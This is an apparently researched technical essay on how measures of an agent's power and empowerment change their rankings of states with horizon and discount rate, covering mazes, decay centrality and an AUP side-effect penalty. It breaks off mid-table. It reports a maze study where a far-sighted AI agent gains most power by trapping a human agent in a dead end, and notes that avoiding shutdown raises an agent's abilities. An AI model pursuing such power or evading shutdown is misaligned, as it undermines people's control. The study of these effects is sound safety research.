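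A ranking can also reverse without corridors or terminal states. To illustrate the formula, Turner calculates the POWER of a state whose number of options cycles forever through 1, 3, 2, 1 and 1. Another state in the same illustration has two options at the first step, three at the second and one at every later step. When γ is near 0, this second state has the higher POWER, at 0.667 against 0.5. As γ approaches 1, its POWER approaches 0.5, while that of the cycling state approaches 0.583, the average over its five-step cycle. By Turner's formulas, the ranking reverses at a γ of about 0.74.

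### What matters near γ = 0 and near γ = 1

All these reversals fit a general account that Turner illustrates with a small diagram. In state 1, the agent has three actions:

- Stay in state 1.
- Go down to state 3, which leads to two terminal states.
- Go up to state 2, which leads to a passing state and then to three terminal states.

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Going down leads to state 3, which has a POWER of 2/3, and going up leads to state 2, which has a POWER of 1/2 + γ/4. Going down therefore seeks more POWER than going up when γ is below 2/3, and less POWER when γ is above 2/3.

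In the limit at γ = 0, only the next step counts, so a state's POWER is the average reward of its best successor, where successors are the states the agent can enter from it in one step. If actions are deterministic and rewards are independent and identically distributed, a state with more successors has more POWER. Turner concludes that the actions that seek the most POWER at γ = 0 lead to the states with the most successors. Because POWER varies continuously with γ, a state with more successors also has more POWER over some range of γ above 0. If two states have equally many successors, as college and trade school do, they tie at γ = 0, and later steps determine which has more POWER just above 0.

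Turner's caption for the diagram mistakenly ranks going down above staying when γ is near 0. State 1 has three successors, including itself, and state 3 has two, so at γ = 0 staying leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going down to 2/3. Staying ranks first at every discount rate in this diagram. Even if the agent never went up, it could remain where it is or take one step and then choose between two terminal states, which are the same options that the student has at trade school. State 1's POWER is therefore at least 2/3 + γ²/12. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, this exceeds both the 2/3 for going down and the 1/2 + γ/4 for going up.

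As γ approaches 1, the first few steps lose all their weight, and only the ways the agent could spend its time in the long run matter. Turner and colleagues describe these with recurrent state distributions. Each distribution gives the fraction of time the agent spends in each state over an unlimited run under a particular policy. State A has two, each with all the time spent in one terminal state. B has five and C has one. At γ = 1, a state's POWER is the best long-run reward that any of its distributions provides, averaged over goals.

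Counting the distributions that matter is not always enough to compare two states. The household robot in the kitchen can spend all its time in the kitchen, all its time in the study, or half in each. The third option never beats the better of the other two, so only two distributions matter. On the porch, the robot can spend all its time there or divide it equally between the porch and the ramp. Either may be best, depending on the goal, so the porch also has two distributions that matter. But these overlap because both include the porch, so the choice between them is worth less. Turner and colleagues therefore compare states by whether one state's set of distributions contains a copy of the other's, with the states relabelled, rather than by the size of the sets.

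Neither result specifies how close to 0 or 1 the discount rate must be. With a hundred-step corridor in front of B, counting successors ranks A and B correctly at every γ up to 0.993. A researcher who sets γ = 0.99 and assumes this is close enough to 1 for long-run behaviour to decide the ranking would wrongly put B first. At that discount rate, B's POWER is about 0.62, which is lower than A's.

### Does the order settle as γ approaches 1?

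The boat's rankings by n-step empowerment alternate forever as the horizon grows. For a single goal in a world with finitely many states and actions, an agent's best policy can't keep alternating like this as γ approaches 1. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal at every discount rate above some threshold. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) recalls the classical proof that such a policy exists, and that the discount rates from 0 to 1 divide into finitely many segments, each with one fixed optimal policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that above some discount rate, every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal.

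That rate depends on the goal, however, and POWER averages over goals. Suppose an agent can either receive a reward of r forever, or pass through a state with reward 0 and then receive a reward of 1 forever. The second option delays the reward by one step, so the agent takes the first whenever r exceeds γ. At γ = 0.99, an agent with r = 0.995 takes the first option, but it switches to the second once γ exceeds 0.995. Turner uses this example to show that at every γ below 1, some goals have optimal policies that will still change as γ rises. The existence of Blackwell optimal policies therefore does not prove that rankings by POWER stop changing.

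Turner's proof has a gap because it relies on the continuity of POWER to show that the difference between two states' POWER changes sign only finitely often. Continuity doesn't guarantee this. For example, the function x² sin(1/x) is continuous but crosses zero infinitely many times as x approaches 0.

With independent uniform rewards, the conclusion is still correct, but for a different reason. For each goal, the optimal value is the largest of finitely many weighted sums of rewards, one for each policy, with weights that are ratios of polynomials in γ. Averaging over uniform rewards means integrating over regions with flat sides, one for each policy that could be best. The shape of these regions changes type at only finitely many values of γ, and between those values the average is a ratio of polynomials. The difference between two such ratios is either zero throughout an interval or zero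 at finitely many points. Two states can therefore change order only finitely often, and above some discount rate their order is fixed.

### At γ = 1, staying put is never worse

Turner also proves that at γ = 1, if the agent can stay where it is, no other action seeks more POWER. Whatever the agent could do in the long run from the next state, it could also do from the present one by moving there first. The extra step makes no difference, because no finite number of steps has any weight. The present state's POWER, which the agent keeps by staying, is therefore at least as high as the POWER it can expect after any other action.

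It follows that, at γ = 1, the agent can't expect any action to raise its POWER, even if it has no way to stay put. Its POWER can still rise by chance. In a case that Turner considers, every action leads with equal probability to a state with high POWER or one with low POWER. The agent's POWER beforehand is the average of the two, so its POWER rises half the time.

This result is odd because people ordinarily think of power as something they can build up. At γ = 1, delay has no weight, so being able to get something counts as much as having it. A first-year medical student who is certain to qualify already has as much POWER as a doctor with the same prospects. If γ is below 1, the student gains POWER with every year of training, because the doctor's options come closer. Similarly, an agent at the original B gains (1−γ)/3 by moving to the passing state, which is 0.17 at γ = 0.5 but only 0.003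 at γ = 0.99.

A high-POWER state may still not be where an agent should go. Trade school has more POWER than college, but the post about this example points out that for most goals the person should go straight to college, because trade school is a detour unless they want the third career. Even when staying put is the most POWER-seeking choice, an agent usually does better to leave and use its options. Turner compares this to a consumer who earns money to spend it.

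Short-sighted agents also do not particularly favour states with many successors. Turner suggests, without proving it, that they might tend to accumulate short-term POWER, but another result in the thesis is evidence against this. In a deterministic world at γ = 0, with independent and identically distributed rewards, every action that leads to a different state has an equal chance of being the best. If an agent must choose between moving to A and moving to B, A has more POWER at γ = 0 but is the better move for only half of goals, because the agent counts only the reward it gets on arrival and the choice that A provides comes one step later. At γ = 0.1, the share of goals that favours A is still only about 51%. As γ approaches 1, the tendency is much stronger and favours B, which is the better move for five goals in seven.

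The reasoning behind the result at γ = 1 also gives a limit on how quickly an agent can gain POWER at lower discount rates. An agent that takes an action and then acts optimally gets the next state's reward with weight 1−γ and the next state's POWER with weight γ. With independent uniform rewards, an action can therefore raise POWER by at most (1−γ)/2 on average, which is 0.005 at γ = 0.99. This limit doesn't apply to losses. At the same discount rate, an agent one step away from B's five terminal states has a POWER of 0.833, which drops to 0.5 when it enters any one of them.

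## What happens to maps of power in mazes as the horizon grows?

The corridors and docks in the earlier examples were built to produce reversals, but researchers have also computed power for every cell of ordinary mazes and drawn the results as heat maps. Cells with many exits have the most power at short horizons, and cells near the middle of the maze have the most at longer ones. At very long horizons, the differences between cells fade away.

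### Empowerment in a 10 × 10 maze

Klyubin and colleagues drew the first maps of empowerment in a maze. Their maze is a 10 × 10 grid with walls between some of the cells, and the agent can wait. They mapped empowerment at horizons of 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps, and Salge and colleagues later considered a horizon of 100 steps.

| Horizon n | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest empowerment (bits) | 1 | 1.58 | 3.46 | 4.50 | 6.64 |
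| Highest empowerment (bits) | 2.32 | 3.70 | 5.52 | 6.41 | 6.64 |
| Cells within reach | 2 to 5 | 3 to 13 | 11 to 46 | about 23 to 85 | 100 |

With a one-step horizon, only the walls around the agent's own cell matter. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent locked in a room with walls one step away scores the same as an agent in an open field. With a ten-step horizon, an agent can reach 85 of the maze's 100 cells from the best starting cell and about 23 from the worst.

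At 100 steps, every cell scores log₂ 100, so the ranking disappears. Central cells reach this maximum first, and the others catch up later without overtaking them.

Salge and colleagues call the flat map meaningless. They name the problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that can get anywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another. An agent that could sense every action it had ever taken would have the same problem at any horizon, because every action sequence would produce a different result. I think "meaningless" is too strong. The flat map is useless for choosing a move, but it correctly shows that the starting cell makes no difference to where an agent could be 100 steps later.

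### Why a local count tracks a global one

Klyubin and colleagues also found that cells with high ten-step empowerment tend to have a low average distance to all other cells. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *On Preferred States of Agents*, tested this link in larger worlds using a state's closeness centrality, which is 1 divided by the sum of its distances to all other states. Computing closeness centrality requires the whole map, whereas computing n-step empowerment requires only the part within n steps of the state.

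Their first world was the grid with a pushable box. Starting with the agent on top of the box, they generated all 419,121 states it could reach in 30 actions, then compared closeness with 3-, 5- and 7-step empowerment. The two measures rose together as the agent approached the box, but only once the box was within the empowerment horizon of 3, 5 or 7 steps. Farther away, empowerment was constant, so it did not indicate which direction led to the box.

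The second world was a random network of 400,000 nodes, in which a few nodes have very many links. Two-step empowerment correlated well with closeness among the most central nodes, and three-step empowerment correlated better. At longer horizons, up to seven steps, the agent could reach almost everything from almost anywhere, and the correlation weakened at the central nodes.

If the agent can wait and every state can be reached, a state's total distance to all others equals the number of states out of reach at step 0, plus the number out of reach at step 1, and so on until none are left. Each horizon's count is one term of that sum, so ranking states by a single count will often, but not necessarily, give much the same order as ranking them by total distance.

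Anthony and colleagues suggest starting with the lowest possible n and raising it only if the agent can't detect any freedom of action. This saves computation, but it favours short horizons, where nearby walls matter most.

### POWER in a maze

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo at Gladstone AI computed POWER on several grids, using independent uniform rewards. The agent could move in four directions or stay still.

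The main example is a maze of 31 open cells on a 7 × 7 grid. In the first post of the series, Harris reports that a short-sighted agent, with γ = 0.01, has roughly equal POWER at all junctions, less in corridors and least at dead ends. Such an agent puts almost all the weight on the next step, so the values should be close to those at γ = 0, which are 4/5 at a junction with three exits, 3/4 in a corridor and 2/3 at a dead end.

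For a far-sighted agent, a few cells in the middle of the maze have the highest POWER. Harris animated the change as γ increased from 0.01 to 0.99. A 220-cell grid with an irregular layout showed the same shift from local to longer-distance effects.

Harris compares two junctions with three exits each. One is at least 10 steps from the bottom-right corner, while the other is at most 7 steps from every cell. An agent that heads for a cell d steps away and stays there collects that cell's reward with a total weight of γ^(d−1). If the cell with the highest reward is in that corner, the weight at γ = 0.9 is at most 0.39 from the first junction and at least 0.53 from the second. At γ = 0.01, the weight is practically zero from both.

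The two junctions tie at γ = 0 and separate as γ rises, so their ranking does not reverse. A reversal requires one cell to have more exits and the other to be closer to the rest of the maze.

### The smallest maze with a reversal

A maze of seven cells can be shaped like the letter H. Each upright has a junction in the middle and a dead end at either tip, and a single middle cell joins the two junctions. A junction has three exits and the middle cell has two, but the middle cell is within two steps of every other cell.

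With waiting allowed, an agent at a junction can reach 4 cells in one step, 5 in two and all 7 in three. From the middle cell, it can reach 3 cells in one step and all 7 in two. The junction therefore has more empowerment at n = 1, the middle cell has more at n = 2, and they tie from n = 3 on. Anthony and colleagues' rule would stop at n = 1 and so favor the junction, although the middle cell has higher closeness.

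The ranking by POWER also reverses. With independent uniform rewards, a junction has POWER 4/5 at γ = 0 and the middle cell has 3/4. Near γ = 1, an agent goes to the best cell and stays there, so it loses reward only while passing through worse cells on the way. A maze without loops has only one route to each cell, so the average loss depends on the total distance to the other cells. This total is 10 steps from the middle cell and 11 from a junction, so the middle cell has more POWER.

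A different distribution of goals gives exact values. Suppose one cell, chosen at random, is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. In a maze of N cells, POWER is then 1/N times the sum of 1, for the agent's own cell, and γ^(d−1) for each other cell at distance d. For the H:

| γ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 0.589 | 0.714 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| Middle cell | 0.486 | 0.714 | 0.943 | 0.994 |
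| Dead end | 0.316 | 0.500 | 0.867 | 0.986 |

The crossing point is exactly 1/2. Under single-cell goals, POWER ranks cells in the same order as decay centrality, a measure from network theory that sums δᵈ over all other nodes, where δ corresponds to γ. Results about decay centrality therefore also apply to POWER under these goals, as long as the agent can wait.

Coroničová Hurajová, Gago and Madaras (2018), in *On Decay Centrality in Graphs*, analyse the seven-node tree (a network without loops) that has the shape of this H. They checked every tree of 4 to 20 nodes by computer. In trees of up to six nodes, two nodes whose scores differ at one δ between 0 and 1 never tie at another, so their order cannot change. Two of the 11 trees with seven nodes have such ties, and at 20 nodes all but 1,265 of the 823,065 trees have them. Most of those 20-node trees could not be drawn as grid mazes, where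 a cell has at most four exits, but given these counts, the H does not seem to be a rare exception.

They also conjecture that rectangular grids without walls never have such ties. Harris's 3 × 3 open grid fits this conjecture, since its centre has both the most exits and the shortest distances. In a grid with walls, the cell with the most exits may not have the shortest distances.

*On Decay Centrality* (Tsakas, 2016) proves the corresponding result for the top of the ranking. The leading node has the most neighbours when δ is low enough and the highest closeness when δ is high enough. Tsakas also simulated random networks of 10 to 200 nodes, 10,000 for each setting. With 50 nodes and a 5% chance of a link between any two, 4,079 of the 10,000 networks had no node with both the most neighbours and the highest closeness, so the leader had to change at some δ. In dense networks, some node almost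 always had both. Mazes are sparse, so the 5% result is more relevant to them, although random networks have many more shortcuts than mazes do.

### How much do the differences matter?

Harris accurately describes the pattern in the maze results when he says that POWER becomes concentrated in fewer cells as the agent becomes more far-sighted. But he rescaled the colours in each frame of the animation, so the brightest cell always has the most POWER, however small its lead.

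Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1−γ. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring cells therefore differ by at most 0.01. As γ approaches 1, every cell in Harris's maze approaches the same POWER, 31/32, because the agent can walk to the best cell and stay there. The map of POWER becomes as flat as the map of 100-step empowerment, but the cells can still have a strict ranking at every γ below 1.

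The gap persists if the measure is average optimal value, which isn't divided by the total weight. In the H with single-cell goals, the middle cell's lead over a junction approaches 1/7 as γ approaches 1, because its total distance to the seven possible goals is one step shorter. At γ = 0.99, the lead is 0.14 on a value of about 98.

Harris tentatively suggests that the concentration of power may be a sign of competition, since several far-sighted agents might want the same few cells. This is weak evidence because the gaps in power between cells are small. A patient agent that starts in the wrong cell loses only a few steps of reward, unless another agent can block its way.

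### Does POWER always rise with γ?

In a note to the maze results, Harris says that POWER always increases with γ because optimal value does, but this doesn't follow. When rewards are never negative, optimal value can't fall as γ rises, since no reward loses weight. But POWER divides by the total weight, which also rises.

It is nearly true in Harris's mazes, where POWER can never fall as γ rises, because the agent can wait in every cell. Suppose an agent has a good policy for γ = 0.5, which puts half of the weight on the first state it enters, a quarter on the second, and so on. At γ = 0.9 it can get the same weighted average by following the same route more slowly. It takes the first step at once. After that, at each step, it moves on with probability 1/9 and otherwise waits. Half of the weight then falls on the first state it enters, a quarter on the second, and so on, just as before.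 For a general increase from γ to γ′, the probability of moving on is

p = [γ/(1−γ)] / [γ′/(1−γ′)]

which is less than 1 whenever γ′ is higher than γ. The best policy at γ′ does at least as well as this slowed one for every goal, so the average over goals can't fall.

The argument fails if the agent's route includes a place where it can't wait. The household robot can't park on the ramp, so the porch's POWER falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as γ rises. POWER can also stay constant, as it does when the robot is switched off.

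Even where POWER can't fall, a state can gain POWER and still drop in rank. In the H-shaped maze, every cell gains POWER as γ rises, but the middle cell gains it faster than the junctions and overtakes them.

### Two agents in the same maze

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, put two agents with unrelated goals in the 31-cell maze. The first, which stands for a human, learns its policies alone. The second, which stands for a powerful AI, then learns the best responses to those policies. Each agent can be in any of the 31 cells, so there are 961 joint states, and each agent has its own POWER in every one.

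The correlation between the two agents' POWERs across all states was used to measure how far their interests conflict. A negative correlation means states that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents may not share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

When the agents can pass through each other, the conflict is weaker at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.1, contrary to what one might expect from the concentration of POWER. Forbidding them to share a cell reduces the conflict at γ = 0.1, because both agents then have less POWER when they are next to each other than when they are apart. At γ = 0.99, the same rule increases the conflict. The AI agent has the most POWER when the human agent is in a dead-end corridor and the AI agent is close enough to block the exit.

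Harris and Suo varied γ and noticed that this advantage appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above 0.9, but they give no figures for the change. Someone who mapped the maze only at γ = 0.1 would conclude that the rule against sharing a cell makes the agents' interests less opposed, and would see no sign of the blocked corridor. Gladstone AI has released its code for estimating POWER as POWERplay, so other researchers can repeat the sweep or try it on other mazes.

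## Does combining many horizons into one score remove the reversals?

Several researchers have tried to avoid choosing one horizon by combining many into a single score. This removes some ranking reversals, including the endless alternation in rank between the boat's two starting points. Other reversals remain, but they occur at particular values of the combined score's weight, cut-off or discount rate instead of at particular horizons.

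### Adding up the horizons

In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider and colleagues propose discounted empowerment, a weighted sum of n-step empowerment at successive horizons:

E_λ(s) = E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + … + λᴴE_(H+1)(s)

The weight λ is above 0 and at most 1, and H sets the cut-off. The paper uses λ = 0.95 and H = 32, the length of one run. The agent plans with a separate discount rate, γ = 0.99.

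The discounted sum over horizons was meant to avoid the flat maps that appear at long horizons. Empowerment was mapped at 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps on a grid where the agent can wait, and the 32-step map is mostly uniform. The discounted map still shows differences between cells because the sum includes the short horizons.

In the H-shaped maze, combining the horizons into one score breaks the tie at long horizons, but the ranking of a junction and the middle cell still reverses, depending on λ. The junction leads by log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, at one step. The middle cell leads by log₂(7/5), or 0.485 bits, at two steps, and the combined score multiplies this lead by λ. Later horizons add the same amount to both scores, so the junction ranks higher when λ is below 0.855 and the middle cell ranks higher when λ is above it. At λ = 0.95 and H = 32, the middle cell leads by only 0.05 on a score of about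 45.

Schneider and colleagues claim that discounted empowerment makes it unnecessary to choose a horizon suited to the environment. The hub and the corridor are a simple test of this, if the corridor's branches never merge. The hub then scores 2 bits at every horizon, while the corridor scores 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 bits at horizons one to six. Summed over those six horizons, the two states tie when

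2(1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + λ⁴ + λ⁵) = λ + 2λ² + 3λ³ + 4λ⁴ + 5λ⁵

which happens at a λ of about 0.84. The hub ranks higher below this crossing point and the corridor above it. The crossing point also depends on the cut-off:

| Horizons in the sum | Crossing point |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | none (the hub leads at every λ below 1) |
| 1 to 6 | 0.84 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.69 |
| all | 0.67 |

Even with λ fixed at 0.95, the hub ranks higher if the sum stops at five steps and the corridor ranks higher if it stops at six. Anyone who uses discounted empowerment has to choose λ and H instead of n.

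The sum does remove some reversals. In the original example, where all the corridor's branches merge at step 6, the hub never scores below the corridor, whatever the values of λ and H. The corridor's lead at four and five steps is too small and comes too late to make up for its deficit at shorter horizons. The boatyard always ranks above the west-bank dock, because its constant 1.58 bits add up to more than the dock's values, which alternate between 1 bit and 2.

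The number of reversals that can remain is also limited. With a fixed cut-off, the difference between two states' scores is a polynomial in λ whose coefficients are the differences at successive horizons. By Descartes' rule of signs, this polynomial changes sign over positive λ at most as many times as its coefficients do. As λ rises, two states therefore change order at most as many times as they do in n-step empowerment as n rises to H + 1, and a state that leads at every horizon also leads at every λ.

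### Does the choice of λ matter in practice?

Schneider and colleagues tested whether pretraining on discounted empowerment helps agents learn. They first rewarded agents for occupying cells with high empowerment, for 16 million steps in total, and then trained them to reach a particular goal cell. With two simple learning algorithms, REINFORCE and actor-critic, they repeated the second stage for every possible goal cell, which took 835 runs per algorithm.

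The prepared agents learned to reach their goals faster than agents that started from scratch. Among REINFORCE agents, preparation with n-step empowerment helped less when n was too short or too long. Discounted empowerment worked best, and its results hardly changed with λ. Among more advanced algorithms, preparation gave no clear improvement for PPO, but DQN agents learned faster and ended up performing better.

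This is good evidence that λ needs less tuning than n for this purpose, but it doesn't show that λ has no effect on rankings. The first stage teaches an agent to travel towards high-scoring cells, so the results would hardly change if the highest-scoring cells were in the same part of the grid at every λ tested, even if many other pairs of cells changed order. The evidence also comes from a small navigation task. When Schneider and colleagues added noise that made the agent veer left or right on 20% of its moves, they prepared the agents with five-step empowerment rather than the discounted version.

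At λ = 0.95 and H = 32, about half of the weight falls on horizons of ten steps or fewer. This weighting suits a grid that an agent can cross in a few dozen moves. Nothing beyond step 33 affects the score, so it would not suit a world where the important choices come after a thousand steps.

### Looking past the last step of a plan

n-step empowerment counts a state even if the agent can do nothing more from there. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, try to correct this with soft-horizon empowerment, which adds a second horizon, m, after the first. They argue that different parts of a game may need different horizons. A human player, they suggest, examines a few moves precisely and has only a hazy idea of what follows.

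Their method chooses among action sequences in three steps:

1. List every sequence of n actions, and work out where the agent could be m steps after completing each one.
2. Group together sequences that lead to overlapping sets of possible futures. Each group is a "strategy", such as clearing a doorway.
3. From each group, keep the sequence that contributes most to (n+m)-step empowerment. In a deterministic world, this contribution is roughly the share of final states that the agent reaches by starting with that sequence.

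They tried this in a simplified Pac-Man game, where three ghosts chase a player through a maze. A captured player can no longer move, so its empowerment is zero. The method had no instruction to survive. With m = 0, the player made no effort to avoid the ghosts, and raising n from 1 to 4 didn't help it survive longer. Being caught at step n counted as one more reachable result. The player survived longer on average with m = 1, and longer still with each further increase in m, up to 4. These averages cover 100 games from each of three starting positions for every combination of n and m.

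The comparison exaggerates the weakness of ordinary empowerment. An agent that moves to whichever neighbouring state has the highest n-step empowerment already takes account of what it could do after its next move, so it would also tend to avoid capture. But the experiment shows why an agent shouldn't judge a plan only by the number of places where it could end.

The choice of m still affects what the agent does. In a game based on Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a small space, a box blocks a door between two rooms. Anthony and colleagues let the player keep two of the 256 possible four-step sequences. With m = 3, it usually kept one that pushed the box to one side of the door and one that pushed it through. With m = 5, in 92.7% of cases, instead of pushing the box aside, it stood just below the untouched box, where it could still push the box either way later. It can reach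 38 states from there, compared with 31 if it clears the door at once. This may not be a ranking reversal in the strict sense, because m also affects how the method groups sequences.

A larger puzzle had three trapped boxes. With n = 14 and m = 5, the player fully recovered one box in 81% of runs, another in 69%, and the third in 43%. Fully recovering the third box takes more than 14 steps.

The ranking can still strictly reverse. For example, an agent might stand one step from both the hub and the start of the original corridor, and plan only its first move (n = 1). The method then compares the hub and the corridor at horizon m, so it prefers the hub at m = 1 and 2, the corridor at m = 4 and 5, and the hub again from m = 6 on. The second horizon lets the method detect dead ends up to m steps beyond the plan, but the method still excludes everything after n + m steps.

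### Stopping at a random time

Ji and colleagues' version of empowerment uses a random stopping time instead of a hard cut-off. The run ends at time t with probability (1−γ)γᵗ, so every future step has some weight. Empowerment is then the most information that the agent's choice of behaviour can carry about the state in which the run ends.

This version can also reverse rankings. State A leads directly to two terminal states, and state B leads to five through an intermediate state. From A, the final state reveals the agent's choice unless the run ends before the first move, so A's score is γ × log₂ 2 = γ bits. From B, the final state reveals the choice only if the run lasts at least two steps, so B's score is γ² × log₂ 5, or 2.32γ² bits. A ranks higher when γ is below about 0.43, where the scores tie, and B ranks higher when γ is above it.

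These scores are weighted averages of n-step empowerment, so they rank A and B in the same order as discounted empowerment does with λ = γ and no cut-off. In other deterministic worlds, the random-time score can never exceed that average but can fall below it. This can happen because the agent has to use one set of plans for all possible stopping times, even if different plans would be best for different horizons, and because the final state may not reveal when the run ended.

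Ji and colleagues' own maps contain a similar change. They computed empowerment for grids in which a narrow door connects two sides of a room. In one grid, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives more weight to the distant future, moves the highest scores from the open space near the centre of each side to the door. From the door, the agent can quickly enter either side.

### Counting whole paths

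Another approach is to count the paths an agent could take rather than the states where it could end up. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig measure a person's influence over everything that happens within T steps. In a deterministic world, this influence is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories.

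The number of possible paths from the corridor stays at 16 even after its branches merge, compared with four from the hub. The ranking therefore changes only once, around the tie at T = 3. The corridor then stays ahead at every longer horizon, even though from step 6 on the agent is in the same terminal state whatever it did earlier. This ranking makes sense for someone who cares which path the agent takes, but the measure doesn't show the dead end to someone who cares where the agent ends up.

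Counting trajectories can also create reversals that depend on when an agent uses its options. Suppose one person can wait or enter one of four rooms, and must stay in any room they enter. Another can flip one of three pixels or do nothing at each step. By the formulas in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' paper, the first person has 4T + 1 possible trajectories over T steps, one for each combination of room and entry time and one for never entering. The second has 4ᵀ. The first person leads by 5 to 4 when T = 1, but the second leads by 16 to 9 when T = 2. The second person's influence grows faster because they can choose again at every step.

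### Counting goals attained

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by the goals that the person could attain. They want an AI system to preserve and increase human power without having to guess what anyone's goals are. A goal g is a set of states, and the person attains it by entering any of them. For a person in state s who pursues g, the capability C(s, g) is

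- 1 if s is already in g,
- 0 if s is outside g and the world has ended,
- γ_h times the average of C(s′, g) over possible next states s′ otherwise.

This is a discounted probability of success. If a person is certain to attain a goal in exactly d steps, its capability is γ_h^d. The person's power combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

I(s) = log₂ [sum over goals g of C(s, g)^ζ]

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives reliable success more weight than uncertain success. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2.

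One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms requires an unattained goal to have a capability below 1, because goals can become irrelevant over time. The axioms don't determine the value of γ_h, or even require each step of delay to reduce capability by a constant factor. Heitzig and Potham chose a constant factor because it is the simplest form that satisfies the axioms.

A and B change order under this measure too. Suppose each individual state is a possible goal, as Heitzig and Potham suggest for tree-shaped worlds, and let ζ = 2. The sum inside the logarithm is 1 + 2γ_h² for A and 1 + γ_h² + 5γ_h⁴ for B. The 1 represents the current state, which the person has already attained. The two sums are equal when γ_h² = 1/5, so A ranks higher when γ_h is below about 0.45 and B ranks higher above that.

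The exponent ζ also affects the timescale. A goal that is certain after d steps contributes γ_h^(ζd), so at ζ = 2 the effective discount rate is γ_h². With γ_h = 0.99, this reduces the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50. Raising ζ to favour reliable options therefore also favours quick ones.

Another axiom, delay invariance, prevents one kind of reversal. Under this axiom, multiplying all of a person's capabilities by the same factor in both situations being compared can't change which ranks higher. So if every goal in both moves back by ten steps, the order stays the same. The axiom doesn't apply to A and B, because their options arrive after different delays.

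The discount rate can change what a robot does with this measure. In an example from the same paper, a person wants a robot to do one of two things but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The robot decides how many times to ask for confirmation, and any inconsistent answer sends them back to the start. Each order or confirmation takes one step. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives these capabilities for whichever of the two goals the person has:

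| γ_h | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the first order | 0.810 | 0.891 | 0.896 |
| Ask for one confirmation | 0.768 | 0.964 | 0.976 |
| Ask for two confirmations | 0.662 | 0.958 | 0.978 |

The ranking of obeying at once and asking for one confirmation reverses at a γ_h of about 0.936. A robot that tries to maximize the person's immediate power would act without checking if γ_h is below that value and would check at least once if γ_h is above it.

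Their full objective uses γ_h to define power at one moment and a second discount rate, γ_r, to set how much people's power at later times counts. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presents an earlier version and includes an experiment with both rates set to 0.99. In all five training runs, a robot in a small grid learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go. The experiment doesn't show whether the robot would do the same at lower rates.

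Ruiz-Serra and colleagues adapt the capability formula to goals about whole trajectories and allow γ_h = 1, which removes the penalty for delay. The window T then takes the place of the discount rate. If the terminal states are the goals, a person at A can attain two of them in a one-step window and a person at B can attain none. With two or more steps, the person at B can attain five and the person at A still only two.

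If γ_h is below 1, both settings matter. A person can't be sure they have achieved the goal "never enter the room" until the window ends, so even someone certain to succeed has a capability of only γ_h^T. At γ_h = 0.9, that is 0.59 in a five-step window and 0.12 in a twenty-step window. The same kind of goal counts for less in the longer window, although the person is equally able to stay out of the room.

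In a world that always ends, a measure of power can omit both the horizon and the discount rate by counting the goals a person could attain, however long they take. B then always outranks A, even with a thousand-step corridor in front of B. This removes the reversal by giving delay no weight, which conflicts with Heitzig and Potham's reason for discounting.

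## How does the discount rate change what a safety penalty punishes?

An AI system can complete its task and still do damage that nobody thought to forbid, such as breaking a vase in its way. Listing every possible side effect is impractical, so some researchers penalize an agent for changing what it could do afterwards. Calculating this penalty requires measuring what the agent could do, which includes choosing how much weight to give the future.

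One safety penalty uses optimal values, as POWER does, so its time horizon depends on the discount rate γ. Changing γ can change which of two actions is penalized more.

### Delaying one goal or destroying another

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced this penalty under the name attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer gives the agent a main task and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each action a in state s, AUP compares how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary goal after taking a with how well it could after doing nothing, written ∅:

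Penalty(s, a) = sum over auxiliary goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward for goal i if the agent takes action a now and then acts as well as possible for that goal. The agent's reward for each action is then

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the reward for the main task, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and Scale(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅).

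The penalty applies to increases in ability as well as decreases. An agent that avoids a planned shutdown can do more afterwards than if it had done nothing, and Turner and colleagues wanted AUP to discourage that too.

Suppose a household robot has two auxiliary goals, each worth 1 per step once the robot achieves it. If it does nothing now, it could have a lamp on from step 1, or a garden shed open from step 20. Two actions would affect these goals:

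- Blocking the lamp. The robot puts a heavy box in front of the switch, so the earliest it could turn on the lamp is step 6.
- Losing the key. The robot drops the only key to the shed down a drain, so it can never open the shed.

A reward of 1 per step from step k onward is worth γᵏ/(1−γ). The penalty is therefore (γ − γ⁶)/(1−γ) for blocking the lamp and γ²⁰/(1−γ) for losing the key. The last column of the table gives the penalty for losing the key if the shed were 200 steps away.

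| γ | Effective horizon | Blocking the lamp | Losing the key (20 steps) | Losing the key (200 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 0.00 |
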